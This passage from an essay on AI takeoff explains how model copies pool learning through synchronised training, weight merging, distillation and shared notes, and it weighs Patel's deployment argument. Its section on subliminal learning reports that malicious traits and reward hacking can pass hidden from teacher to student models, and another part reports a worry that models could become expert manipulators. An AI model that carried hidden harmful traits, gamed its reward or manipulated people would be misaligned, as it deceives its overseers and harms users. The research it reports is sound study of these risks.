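Schaipp also points out that the 2018 formula wrongly implies that a batch of one example always makes the best use of data. In experiments with today's standard training method, the best batch is much bigger. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found the same problem in runs that keep the learning rate constant for most of training. Early in training, small batches needed less text to reach a given performance target, as the formula predicts. Later in training they needed more, and runs below a certain batch size couldn't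 reach the target at all. This is probably the overshooting problem again, made worse by the noisier steps of small batches.

Averaging over more copies can therefore save some compute as well as time, up to a point. But lowering the learning rate also removes noise and needs no extra copies. Where neither effect dominates, the batch size hardly matters. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens had almost the same error with a batch of 2 million tokens as with one of 256,000, so eight times as many copies could have done the training in an eighth of the steps.

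These results matter for takeoff because the length of a training run limits how fast one generation of AI can replace another. A run on 15 trillion tokens with batches of 17 million tokens takes about 900,000 steps. At five seconds per step, that would take 52 days. A run that long could probably use somewhat bigger batches, but even an unlimited supply of chips wouldn't cut it to a few hours. For that, developers would need faster steps or an algorithm that learns more from each step.

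### Synchronising less often

In ordinary data parallelism, the copies exchange updates after every training step. For a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, one update is 16 trillion bits and would take about 27 minutes to send at 10 billion bits a second. Developers therefore keep the chips close together and connect them with much faster links, which wouldn't be possible across the thousand cafés.

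In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication" training). The copies start with the same weights, and each trains alone on its own share of the data for several hundred steps. Each copy then subtracts its starting weights from its current ones and sends the difference. The system averages the differences, uses the average to make one large update, and sends the new weights back to every copy.

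With eight copies that synchronised once every 500 steps, DiLoCo did as well as training that synchronised at every step. At that interval, the 27 minutes in the example above would add about three seconds per step. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.9%.

The method has since worked on a larger scale. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the weights in portions, lets the copies keep training during the exchange and rounds the numbers more coarsely. Together these changes cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold, with similar results. Also in 2025, Zachary Charles and colleagues found that small models did slightly worse with several DiLoCo copies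 than with ordinary training, but that the gap narrowed as the models grew.

So copies can learn together without being in the same building, which removes one practical obstacle to pooling what they learn. Training still takes many sequential steps and about the same total compute. The experiments also trained every copy on similar text. If a thousand copies each did a different job, their weights would probably diverge faster.

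### Merging skills learned apart

It would be more convenient if copies could learn separately for months and combine their skills only at the end. Merging their weights combines a small number of skills surprisingly well.

The basic method is task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. They started with one trained model and made several copies, each of which they trained further on a different task. Subtracting the original weights from a copy's final weights leaves a list of changes, called a task vector. To build a model with several skills, they added the task vectors together, scaled the total up or down, and added it to the original weights:

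merged weights = original weights + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

The number λ controls how strongly the changes apply, and the developer picks it by trying a few values. Merging requires no further training, so it takes almost no compute.

They tested this on eight image-recognition tasks, such as identifying car models, road signs and handwritten digits, and compared the merged model's accuracy on each task with that of the copy specialised for it.

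| Models merged | Accuracy compared with the specialists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 98.9% on average |
| 8 | 91.2% for the best merged model |

Losing 9% of the specialists' accuracy is a modest loss when one model replaces eight, but it could matter a lot in work with many steps. If a job has twenty steps and the model's reliability on each falls from 99% to 90%, its chance of finishing without a mistake falls from 82% to 12%.

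Larger language models seem to lose less when merged. In 2024, Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight specialist models with 1 billion to 64 billion weights each. Merging worked better when the models were larger and when the original model was already good at the tasks. The merged models also did well on tasks that none of the specialists had trained on, often better than a single model trained on all eight tasks. At the largest sizes, simple averaging did about as well as more elaborate methods.

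However, each additional specialist adds less than the one before. A 2025 study of scaling laws for merging found that the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of models merged. If so, going from one model to two achieves half of the improvement possible from merging, and going from two to four achieves another quarter. Merging a thousand copies would then be only slightly better than merging fifty.

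Merging, like averaging, affects takeoff mainly by saving calendar time. Eight copies can learn eight skills in the time it takes one copy to learn one, and the developers don't have to coordinate the copies. But the eight training runs use as much compute as they would if done one after another, and a single model trained on all eight tasks would usually be at least as good at them.

### Interference and forgetting

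Merged models lose accuracy because different skills use the same weights, a problem called interference. For example, if training on pricing raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.4 and training on negotiation lowers it from 1.0 to 0.7, adding both changes gives 1.1, which suits neither skill. With two skills, the damage is small because most weights that matter to one don't matter much to the other, but with each extra skill, more of the important weights have competing uses.

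Some merging methods, such as TIES (2023), are designed to limit the damage. TIES drops the smallest changes, which are often noise. Where the remaining changes to a weight point in opposite directions, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, it would pick the increase and set the weight to 1.4, so the pricing skill would survive intact but the negotiation skill would lose whatever depended on that weight. Larger models have more weights to spread their skills over, which probably helps explain why they merge better.

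Forgetting has the same cause but happens inside a single copy. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. The new training did not reward keeping the old answers, so the updates changed whichever weights reduced the new errors.

The usual way to keep a model from losing old skills is to keep mixing old training material with the new. Copies that synchronise frequently get this mix automatically, because while one copy studies pricing, others are still practising arithmetic and French, and the average update reflects all of it. A copy that trains alone on a narrow job such as pricing may, after a year, be excellent at it but worse at everything else. Merging that copy with the others would then spread its losses along with its skill.

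Developers can avoid both problems by leaving the original weights unchanged and storing each new skill in a small separate file of adjustments, called an adapter. The café's manager would load the pricing adapter to set prices and the negotiation adapter to talk to suppliers, so neither skill could damage the other. But when a supplier offers cheaper beans in return for a promise to keep prices down, the manager needs both skills at once, and loading both adapters brings the interference back.

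## Passing knowledge on through outputs and written notes

If the café chain replaces its AI managers with a newer model built to a different design, the old managers' weights and adapters won't work in it. The new model can still learn by imitating the old managers' outputs or reading their notes.

### What the student learns to match

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them like any other text. The two models can then have completely different designs.

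But the teacher's text leaves out much of what the teacher computed. Before a language model picks a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose the teacher continues "The milk arrives on" with "Monday" 60% of the time, "Tuesday" 30% of the time and other days for the rest. A student that sees only "Monday" can't tell that "Tuesday" was a good alternative and "Neptune" wasn't. It could learn this from repeated samples, but it would need about 2,400 of that one sentence to estimate the 60% with a typical error of one percentage point. A student that sees the full list of probabilities gets the exact figure from a single example.

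A student that trains only on the teacher's answers also never sees what to do after a mistake the teacher wouldn't make. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because the player finds out who won but not which moves mattered.

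On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade every move. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher then processes that answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each word. The score for a word is:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a word a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the student gave it 40% and the teacher 60%, the score is about +0.4. Developers can also compare the two models' probabilities for every possible word at each position, which takes more compute but gives a less noisy signal.

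Thinking Machines give an example in which a student model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It did the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher model's scores penalised the words that began each mistaken line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. A pass-or-fail grade would have penalised every part of the attempt equally.

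### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

Distillation that grades every word avoids Turing's limit on how much can be taught by reward alone. Thinking Machines points out that reinforcement learning teaches a roughly fixed number of bits per attempt, while distillation teaches more bits the longer the attempt is.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares the two methods on a model with 8 billion weights. Both runs started from a version of the model already trained on a teacher model's answers. The scores are for AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

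| Training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

Distillation also widened the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 tries at each problem, the starting model solved 90.0% at least once. Reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged, as expected if the "sharpening" explanation is right, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. However, the comparison does not count the training needed to produce the stronger teacher.

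Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model, so the teacher and student were the same size. The copy reached its teacher's level in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for the original run, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calculates that a single update takes almost the same compute under either method, so the reduction comes mainly from needing fewer updates and shorter attempts.

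Distillation can also work with very little training material. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a student model on a single mathematics problem. After 5,120 attempts at that problem, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. It can't have learned much mathematics from the problem itself, so it must have learned mostly from the teacher's scores of its reasoning.

According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, while distillation takes little compute because it passes on a strategy that has already been found. If one reinforcement learning run takes 100 units of compute, teaching the result to five more models would take 5 to 10 units in total, instead of another 500. The first run is still necessary, so distillation speeds up the spread of a skill much more than its discovery.

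If the five other models are identical to the first, copying the file takes even less compute. Distillation is useful when the student differs from the teacher in size or design, or when developers want to combine several teachers.

### From specialists to one general model

Ma, Wei and colleagues at Xiaomi and several universities describe the usual way of combining teachers in *MOPD* (2026):

1. Developers train one general model on examples from every field they care about.
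2. They make several copies and train each by reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering.
3. They make another copy of the general model to serve as the student and give it tasks from all the fields. The specialist in each task's field grades the student's attempt word by word.

Training a separate specialist for each field avoids the conflicting updates caused by reinforcement learning on all the fields at once and the forgetting caused by training on one field after another. It also lets teams work in parallel with different methods, and a failed run in one field doesn't force the others to restart.

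Several developers adopted versions of this in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, entirely replaced its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation.

| Model | Specialists | What the student receives at each word |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | The teacher's probability for every possible word |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash | Five fields | The teacher's probability for the word the student chose, plus a reward for success |
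| Motif 3 | Seven | The teacher's probability for the word the student chose |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | The teacher's probability for every possible word |

The details for the last three come from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Ma and colleagues, *Motif 3* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten specialists, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

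Developers disagree about whether the full list of probabilities is worth using. DeepSeek found that using only the chosen word made training noisy and often unstable. Ma and colleagues found that using only the chosen word worked slightly better than using the teacher's 64 most likely words. Their teachers were specialist models closely related to the student, so the student mostly chose words that the teachers also rated as likely.

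Adding specialists takes little extra compute at this stage. Each of the student's attempts goes to only one teacher, so Solar Open 2 needs no more grading with twelve teachers than with two. Its developers keep one teacher in the GPUs' memory at a time and swap in the others as needed. Training the specialists beforehand takes much more compute.

### How much of the specialists' skill survives

Ma and colleagues measure the share of each specialist's improvement that the combined model keeps:

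share kept = (combined model's score − starting score) / (specialist's score − starting score)

The comparison used a model with 30 billion weights and covered mathematics, software engineering and following instructions. On one set of software problems, the general model scored 35.8, the specialist 51.2 and the combined model 50.4, so the combined model kept 14.6 points, or 95%, of the specialist's 15.4-point gain.

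| How the fields came together | Average share kept |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from specialists | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all fields at once | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| Training on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one field after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

The student matched the specialists in software and instruction following after about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts per field, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 attempts. The whole procedure therefore uses more attempts than mixed training, but it produces a better final model, and the specialists can train at the same time.

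Merging can also come before distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges six specialists' weights to create the student, then distils from the same six. The student kept 97.0% of the specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method.

On the full-size MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion weights, the combined model beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks and lost at most 2.2 points on the other two. Pure distillation gives a student no reason to surpass its teacher, because it gets the best score by behaving exactly like the teacher. Xiaomi's standard recipe adds a second term to the score:

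score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × (reward for success)

The number α sets how much success counts. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the use of this term in a later MiMo model as a way to let the student outperform its teachers.

All these figures measure performance on the kinds of task that the specialists taught. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tested performance on problems outside that range. In a controlled experiment, a small model first learned arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, and a teacher then practised on problems with 11 to 14. The teacher also got better at problems with 15 to 17 operations, which it had never seen. A student taught on the 11-to-14 range picked up 93–96% of the teacher's improvement there, but only 76–86%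 of its improvement on the longer problems.

The results were worse with larger models and real benchmarks. The students reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on the kind of mathematics they had practised, but on harder mathematics they scored 2–16% lower than before any of this training. The loss persisted even with a much larger teacher that was good at the harder problems, so weak teachers don't fully explain it.

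Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that combined two separately taught skills. One student learned programming from one teacher and the handling of long documents from another. It improved at both, but on programming tasks involving long documents it did about as well as it had before learning them. Across three such pairs of skills, students scored 18–24% lower than the best teacher on the combined tasks.

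Wang and colleagues avoided the student's losses on the harder mathematics by using both a stronger teacher and a broader range of practice material. Distillation also did less damage there than the reinforcement learning that produced the specialists did. Still, "94% of the specialists' gain" overstates how much of their general ability survives. A fast takeoff would depend heavily on that ability, because automated researchers would often face problems unlike their training tasks.

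Ma and colleagues repeated their procedure by training new specialists from the combined model and distilling again. On the same scale, where 100% is the first specialists' level, the combined model rose from 94% to 99%. This shows that the cycle can continue, but the second gain was far smaller than the first, so the result doesn't support premise 4. However, they retrained only two of the three specialists in the second round.

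### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data never mentioned owls. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

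They repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made malicious, and filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student then gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of a set of innocent questions, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different base models. To see why, suppose a teacher prefers owls because one of its weights is slightly higher than before, and that this weight also makes it write the digit 7 a little more often. A student with the same starting weights can imitate the extra sevens in the teacher's lists by raising the same weight, which makes it prefer owls too. A student with different starting weights will produce the extra sevens by changing weights unrelated to owls. In a real model, both the trait and the number pattern would be spread over a huge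 number of weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a teacher and student share a starting point and the teacher has moved slightly from it, one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever material the student is trained on. They also demonstrated the effect with a small network that recognised handwritten digits. They gave the network extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained a student to match only those outputs, using pictures of random noise. The student recognised more than half of real digits correctly, but only if it had started from the same weights as the teacher.

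This is a problem for specialist training, which works best under the same condition. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model of different origin, the student got worse. Its score on one competition fell from 65.3 to 51.6, below the 54.5 it had before any specialist training, and with the 64-word method it fell to under 1%. The larger teacher gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student received mostly penalties and little guidance. Larger teachers did work in the Qwen3 experiment, perhaps because the student had first trained on a teacher's answers.

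A shared starting point therefore makes distillation more reliable, but it also lets hidden traits pass from teacher to student. If one specialist learns to exploit its reward, filtering its answers for signs of cheating may not keep the habit out of the combined model. Cloud and colleagues trained students on teachers' answers, so they didn't test on-policy distillation directly. But on-policy distillation trains the student to match its teacher's probabilities, which carry more of the same signal, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to be safer.

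### Notes and skill files

Writing notes takes the least compute of the ways to pass on what an AI copy has learned, because it requires no training. If a copy managing a café finds out that a supplier is dishonest, it can write this down for every other manager to read, whereas averaging what the copies have learned would dilute the lesson.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes several kinds of notes that AI models already use. Chatbots keep short summaries of earlier conversations and read them at the start of new ones. Programming agents read a file of instructions about their current project. The model opens skill files, which hold instructions for particular jobs, only when it needs them. When a long job fills the model's context window (the text it can work with at one time), the model writes a summary and continues from that.

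Patel (2026) argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that notes can't be enough. He imagines a student who has never played the saxophone trying it for one session, then writing notes for the next beginner, who reads them, tries to play, and adds more notes for the one after. He says that no text will let the next student play well at the first attempt, however many students take a turn, and that at some point the experience has to accumulate in one brain. He expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

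The argument is convincing when the reader is a beginner. Thinking Machines make a similar distinction between a scientific result, which is much easier to explain than to find, and a sport, which everyone has to practise because nobody can put muscle memory into words. But a language model is rarely a complete beginner. A clarinettist who picks up a saxophone can use a fingering chart because breath control and reading music carry over. Similarly, a model that already programs well may need only a page of notes to work on an unfamiliar project. How much a model can learn from notes therefore depends on how much of the skill is already in its weights.

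The thought experiment also applies only to written notes. Once one AI student has learned to play, developers can copy its weights to all the others of the same design, which can then play at the first attempt. If the others have a different design, the first student can grade every note they play. They would still have to practise, but probably much less than the first student did.

### Longer contexts and better notes

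*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model should finish each job by writing short memories, which later sessions always read, and longer documentation, which they can look up. It calculates that if the context window holds a million tokens and a job needs half of them, a model that does ten jobs a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each would fill the other half in 50 days. By then a newer model with a longer window may be available, and it can inherit the memories and shorten them.

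The calculation is for one copy. A thousand copies writing at that rate into one shared set of memories would fill the space in 72 minutes. The copies would so have to share most of what they learned as documentation, and each would need to find the right page without knowing in advance what it contained.

Current models aren't especially good at writing notes, because they have to guess what a fresh copy won't know. They also misuse notes, for example by bringing up an old preference when it is irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests addressing this with reinforcement learning. A model would finish a task and write notes, and new copies would then use those notes on similar and dissimilar tasks. The reward would depend on how well they all did, minus a penalty for length. The dissimilar tasks would teach the copies when to ignore the notes. The post presents this as an untested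 sketch.

There is some evidence for a narrower version, in which a model manages notes within one job. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Context-Folding, a method that trains a model to split off part of a job and keep only a summary of the result. The model then needs about a tenth as much text in its context. This helps the model keep track of a long job, but the result doesn't show that notes can replace practice.

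A model also has to spend compute rereading its notes in every session, which it doesn't have to do for knowledge in its weights. Notes probably help a model recombine abilities it already has more than they help it form new ones. If so, Patel is right about skills far from anything in the model's training, while the defenders of notes are right about the many jobs that mostly require local facts.

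### Moving notes into the weights

A model could also read notes once and store their contents in its weights. Thinking Machines tried this by training a model with 8 billion weights on the company's own documents. It tested how well the model knew the documents and how well it still followed instructions.

| Stage | Knowledge of the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
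| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% conversations | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation from the original model | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge but ruined much of its ability to follow instructions. Mixing in conversations reduced the damage. In the last step, the original model graded the new one on ordinary requests, which restored most of the lost ability without erasing the new knowledge. Developers could alternate between training on new documents and this kind of grading, so that a model keeps learning without losing its ability to follow instructions. But the model still got more than half the questions about the documents wrong, and the test covered facts, not skills like playing the saxophone.

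Other researchers want models to update some of their weights during use. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when an input is surprising. A successor called Hope has several sets of weights that change at different speeds, so that the slower ones can retain older knowledge. In one experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion weights was trained to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard version lost much of the first language when it learned the second. A version with three such sets of weights translated almost as well as models that had learned only one language.

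According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the lead researcher, Ali Behrouz, doubts that this is enough to solve continual learning. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, thinks it is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He points out that people still choose and package what the model learns from, whereas a worker has to recognise what is worth learning. The largest model trained from scratch with the Hope design had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Giving each user separate weights would also be expensive, because one set of chips could no longer efficiently serve many users with the same weights.

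### What survives a change of design

Developers often change a model's architecture from one generation to the next. The methods of sharing differ in how well they cope with this.

| What passes to the next model | Does it work with a different architecture? |
|---|---|
| Weights, weight changes and adapters | Generally not |
| Probabilities for each word | Yes, most easily if both models split text into the same tokens |
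| Answers as text | Yes |
| Notes and skill files | Yes, if the new model has the skills to use them |
| Training tasks and verifiers | Yes, but the new model has to practise again |

*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) notes that its specialists share an architecture and a vocabulary of tokens, so their weights can be merged and their probabilities compared token by token. If one model treats "saxophone" as a single token and another splits it into two, their probabilities for the word can't be matched token by token. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that software exists for distilling between models with different vocabularies.

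An old model can teach a new one even if the new one is stronger. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. The difference indicates what the small model learned, and a stronger student can learn that without copying the small model's weaknesses. Developers could therefore run a compute-intensive search on a small model and pass the result to its larger successor.

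If AI systems are redesigning AI, they may change the architecture more often, and each change prevents the new model from directly loading what the old copies had stored only in their weights. A developer with thousands of experienced copies then has to choose between keeping a worse design that can load their experience and adopting a better one that has to be taught. Distillation makes teaching the new model much easier. It also makes hidden traits less likely to reach that model, at least when its starting weights are unrelated to the old ones.

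However, the large savings in these experiments apply to the last stage of training, in student models that already had broad knowledge. Thinking Machines considers knowledge gained in pretraining very difficult to distil, because it involves so much information and each network stores it differently. A model with a new architecture starts with random weights, so it still has to go through most of pretraining. The old model can write better training text for it and teach it specialist skills afterwards, but none of these results suggests that this could cut pretraining from several months to a few days.

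## Pooling the experience of many deployed copies

The café managers could share lessons only because they had learned from their work. If a widely used AI model learned in the same way, its copies would gain experience very quickly. In 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimated how quickly this would happen for GPT2030, his name for a language model of 2030.

### 2,500 years of learning in a day

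Whoever trains a large model has enough chips to run many copies of it afterwards. Steinhardt converted the copies' work into years of human thinking by assuming that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. The compute that trained GPT-3 could have produced about 900 billion tokens, which is 3,400 years of thinking at that speed.

By 2030, he expected developers to train models with about 33,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Bigger models also cost more to run, so the amount of work that this compute could pay for would grow more slowly. He put it at 1.8 million years, with a likely range from 400,000 to 10 million. The rest is division:

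1.8 million years of work ÷ 1.2 years of training = 1.5 million copies

The 1.2 years is an upper limit on how long a training run lasts. A shorter run would need more chips, which could then run more copies. Steinhardt rounded the result down to a million copies working at human speed. Together they would gain a million days of experience in one day, or about 2,700 years, which he rounded to 2,500. He guessed 125 years of learning per day for GPT-4.

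This estimate leaves out the extra compute that copies need to learn. By Steinhardt's figures, training on a token takes about three times as much compute as producing one. The same chips could therefore support at most 500,000 copies that learn from everything they do, which lowers the total to about 1,400 years a day. This reduction matters little given how wide his range is.

His second estimate starts from the number of users. ChatGPT had 13 million users a day in January 2023. If each asked for a few minutes' worth of text, they received about 50,000 days' worth every day. Twenty times as much use, or about 250 million people a day, would bring that to a million days' worth. A headline on OpenAI's *Engineering* news page in October 2026 mentioned over 1 billion ChatGPT users but gave no daily figure. If a quarter of them use it on a given day, and as much as Steinhardt assumed, people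 already supply as much conversation as he projected for 2030.

### A million first days

The "2,500 years of learning" in Steinhardt's calculation is the combined total for a million AI copies that each start as beginners, work for one day and then compare what they learned. This is different from one mind with 2,500 years of experience.

A million AI copies managing cafés on the same day would learn a great deal about deliveries, queues and rude customers, but not whether regulars still come six months after a price rise. Records from cafés that raised their prices six months ago can fill part of that gap. They don't help when each attempt depends on the result of the last, because those attempts have to happen one after another.

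Steinhardt expected little waste from learning in parallel, citing the critical batch size, but that limit concerns how many examples can usefully share one update, not how long real-world examples take to become available. Running the model faster doesn't shorten that wait. He estimated that developers could raise GPT2030's speed from 5 times human speed to 125 times if they accepted a fifth of the total output, but a model managing a business at that speed would still have to wait until autumn for the autumn sales figures. Steinhardt recognised this problem in general terms, listing the time and cost of collecting data from the world among the main obstacles to using such a workforce.

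Steinhardt's estimate fits conversation much better. People react within seconds, and a million copies talking for an hour would together see 114 years of reactions, more than anyone sees in a lifetime. He worried that a model could use this experience to become far better at manipulating people than any con artist.

### Patel's deployment argument

For Steinhardt, parallel learning was one of several advantages that future models would have. Patel thinks it could produce superintelligence by itself. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", which depends on four premises:

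- Copies of a model learn on the job as people do.
- Developers can combine what the copies learn.
- The copies' jobs differ enough for the combined learning to add up.
- None of this needs further algorithmic progress once copies can learn on the job.

One model would then be learning every job in the economy at once. It might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if no AI system ever designed a better one.

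Current models don't satisfy the first premise. Patel describes writing essays with a model that made good suggestions only after he had rewritten its early attempts. When the session ended, it lost what it had learned about his style. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected developers to release something they would call continual learning within a year, and the human-level version to take another five to ten years.

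One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of a fast takeoff, replied to the June post with even odds by the end of 2028. This person expects AI to automate AI research first, and the automated researchers to then solve continual learning within months. Patel finds that very implausible, because the automated researchers would have to solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century while lacking a basic ability that children have. If automated research does come first, a takeoff is already under way by the time copies can learn from their jobs, and pooled experience can add to it but not start it.

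Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to the post, sees the difference between people and models as one of degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do the same through reinforcement learning, but present models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. Both weaknesses are shrinking, so in his view the first premise could become true gradually. thezvi adds that models could transform much of the economy even if it doesn't, because people would build systems around what the models can already do, though the copies would then have nothing to pool.

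The second premise has some support. Patel relays Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could go out to work and a "hive mind" model could then learn from all of them by distillation. Developers already distil about a dozen specialists into one model that keeps most of the specialists' gains on the tasks they practised. But those developers chose the specialists' fields and tasks, whereas a thousand agents returning from a thousand workplaces would bring overlapping, contradictory and sometimes mistaken lessons. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel grants that combining many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's, though he expects developers to manage it in time.

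### How much the thousandth copy adds

Patel's case for learning on the job partly undermines his case for pooling. He describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that her job contains hundreds of such judgements, each specific to how her laboratory prepares its slides, and that nobody would build a training program for every one. This is a good reason to want a model that learns on the job, but what one copy learns about one laboratory's slides is of little use to a copy in another.

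Lessons that apply everywhere add up, but the copies will soon begin to repeat one another's lessons. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He wouldn't be surprised if the improvement followed a power law, with each doubling of the number of copies removing the same fraction of the remaining errors. He gives no exponent, so the two in this table are only illustrations.

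| Copies | Errors left if they fall as *N* to the power −0.1 | Errors left if they fall as *N* to the power −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 13% |
| 1 million | 25% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | 13% | 0.2% |

With the smaller exponent, each halving of errors takes a thousand times as many copies, so the first halving takes a thousand copies and the second takes a million. If the number of copies grew tenfold every year, errors would fall by about a fifth each year, which is useful but not an explosion.

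Patel's loop could still accelerate if a better model attracted more work and so gained experience faster. Suppose the same power law applies to the total experience collected over time. With an exponent of −0.1, each halving of errors will come sooner than the last only if the previous halving multiplied the number of copies by more than a thousand. With −0.3, a factor of about ten is enough. A model that became reliable enough to do a whole job unsupervised might attract ten times as much work, but a thousandfold increase is hard to imagine more than once, because the economy would run out of jobs. The loop's strength therefore depends heavily on the exponent, which Patel doesn't claim to know.

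But in some jobs the rare cases matter most. Suppose that on one working day in a million, a café receives a mislabelled cake that could kill a customer with a nut allergy. A human manager who works 10,000 days in a career has a 1% chance of seeing one. A million AI managers would see about one a day between them, and if they share what they learn, every manager soon knows what to look for. Cutting the error rate from 0.002% to 0.001% may decide whether anybody trusts AI with the job. Surgery, driving and engineering all have rare cases like this, and research may depend on them even more, since one unusual result can be worth more than a thousand ordinary ones.

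A long tail of rare cases also makes the exponent small, because there is always something left to learn but each extra copy finds little of it. Averaging dilutes whatever only one copy has learned, so the allergy warning would spread better as a written note, or as a practice task that developers build from the incident and give to the model many times.

### Whether pooling needs no further progress

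The last premise is that once copies can learn on the job, deploying them is enough to produce rapid improvement. Greenblatt objects that learning as efficiently as people do may take a lot of compute, in which case the improvement might not be rapid. A million copies would then compete for chips with each other and with paying customers.

His figures also suggest a different problem. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that developers will soon train models with 10²⁷. If a model could learn as much as a person from the same data and compute, one training run would give it over 3,000 lifetimes of learning. He argues that such a model would be vastly superhuman almost immediately, whether or not it had jobs in the economy. So either models will learn less efficiently than people for some time, or efficient learning will take more compute than the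 brain uses.

Both possibilities weaken Patel's argument. If copies learn on the job inefficiently, pooling their experience is slow or expensive. If they learn efficiently and cheaply, the algorithm that made this possible is a huge advance and deserves much of the credit for the takeoff. Pooled experience would still be essential in the second case if the 3,000 lifetimes of study material didn't exist, and some people argue that for most jobs it doesn't.

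### Secrets, poison and the price of separate weights

Companies have good reason not to let a shared model learn from their work, because the most valuable lessons, such as how a firm prices its contracts, are often the ones it least wants competitors to have. In *8 Predictions*, Patel expects AI developers to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse. He compares this to Google giving away search. Such offers might persuade a café more easily than a bank or a hospital, so the pooled data would contain less of the work where mistakes do the most harm.

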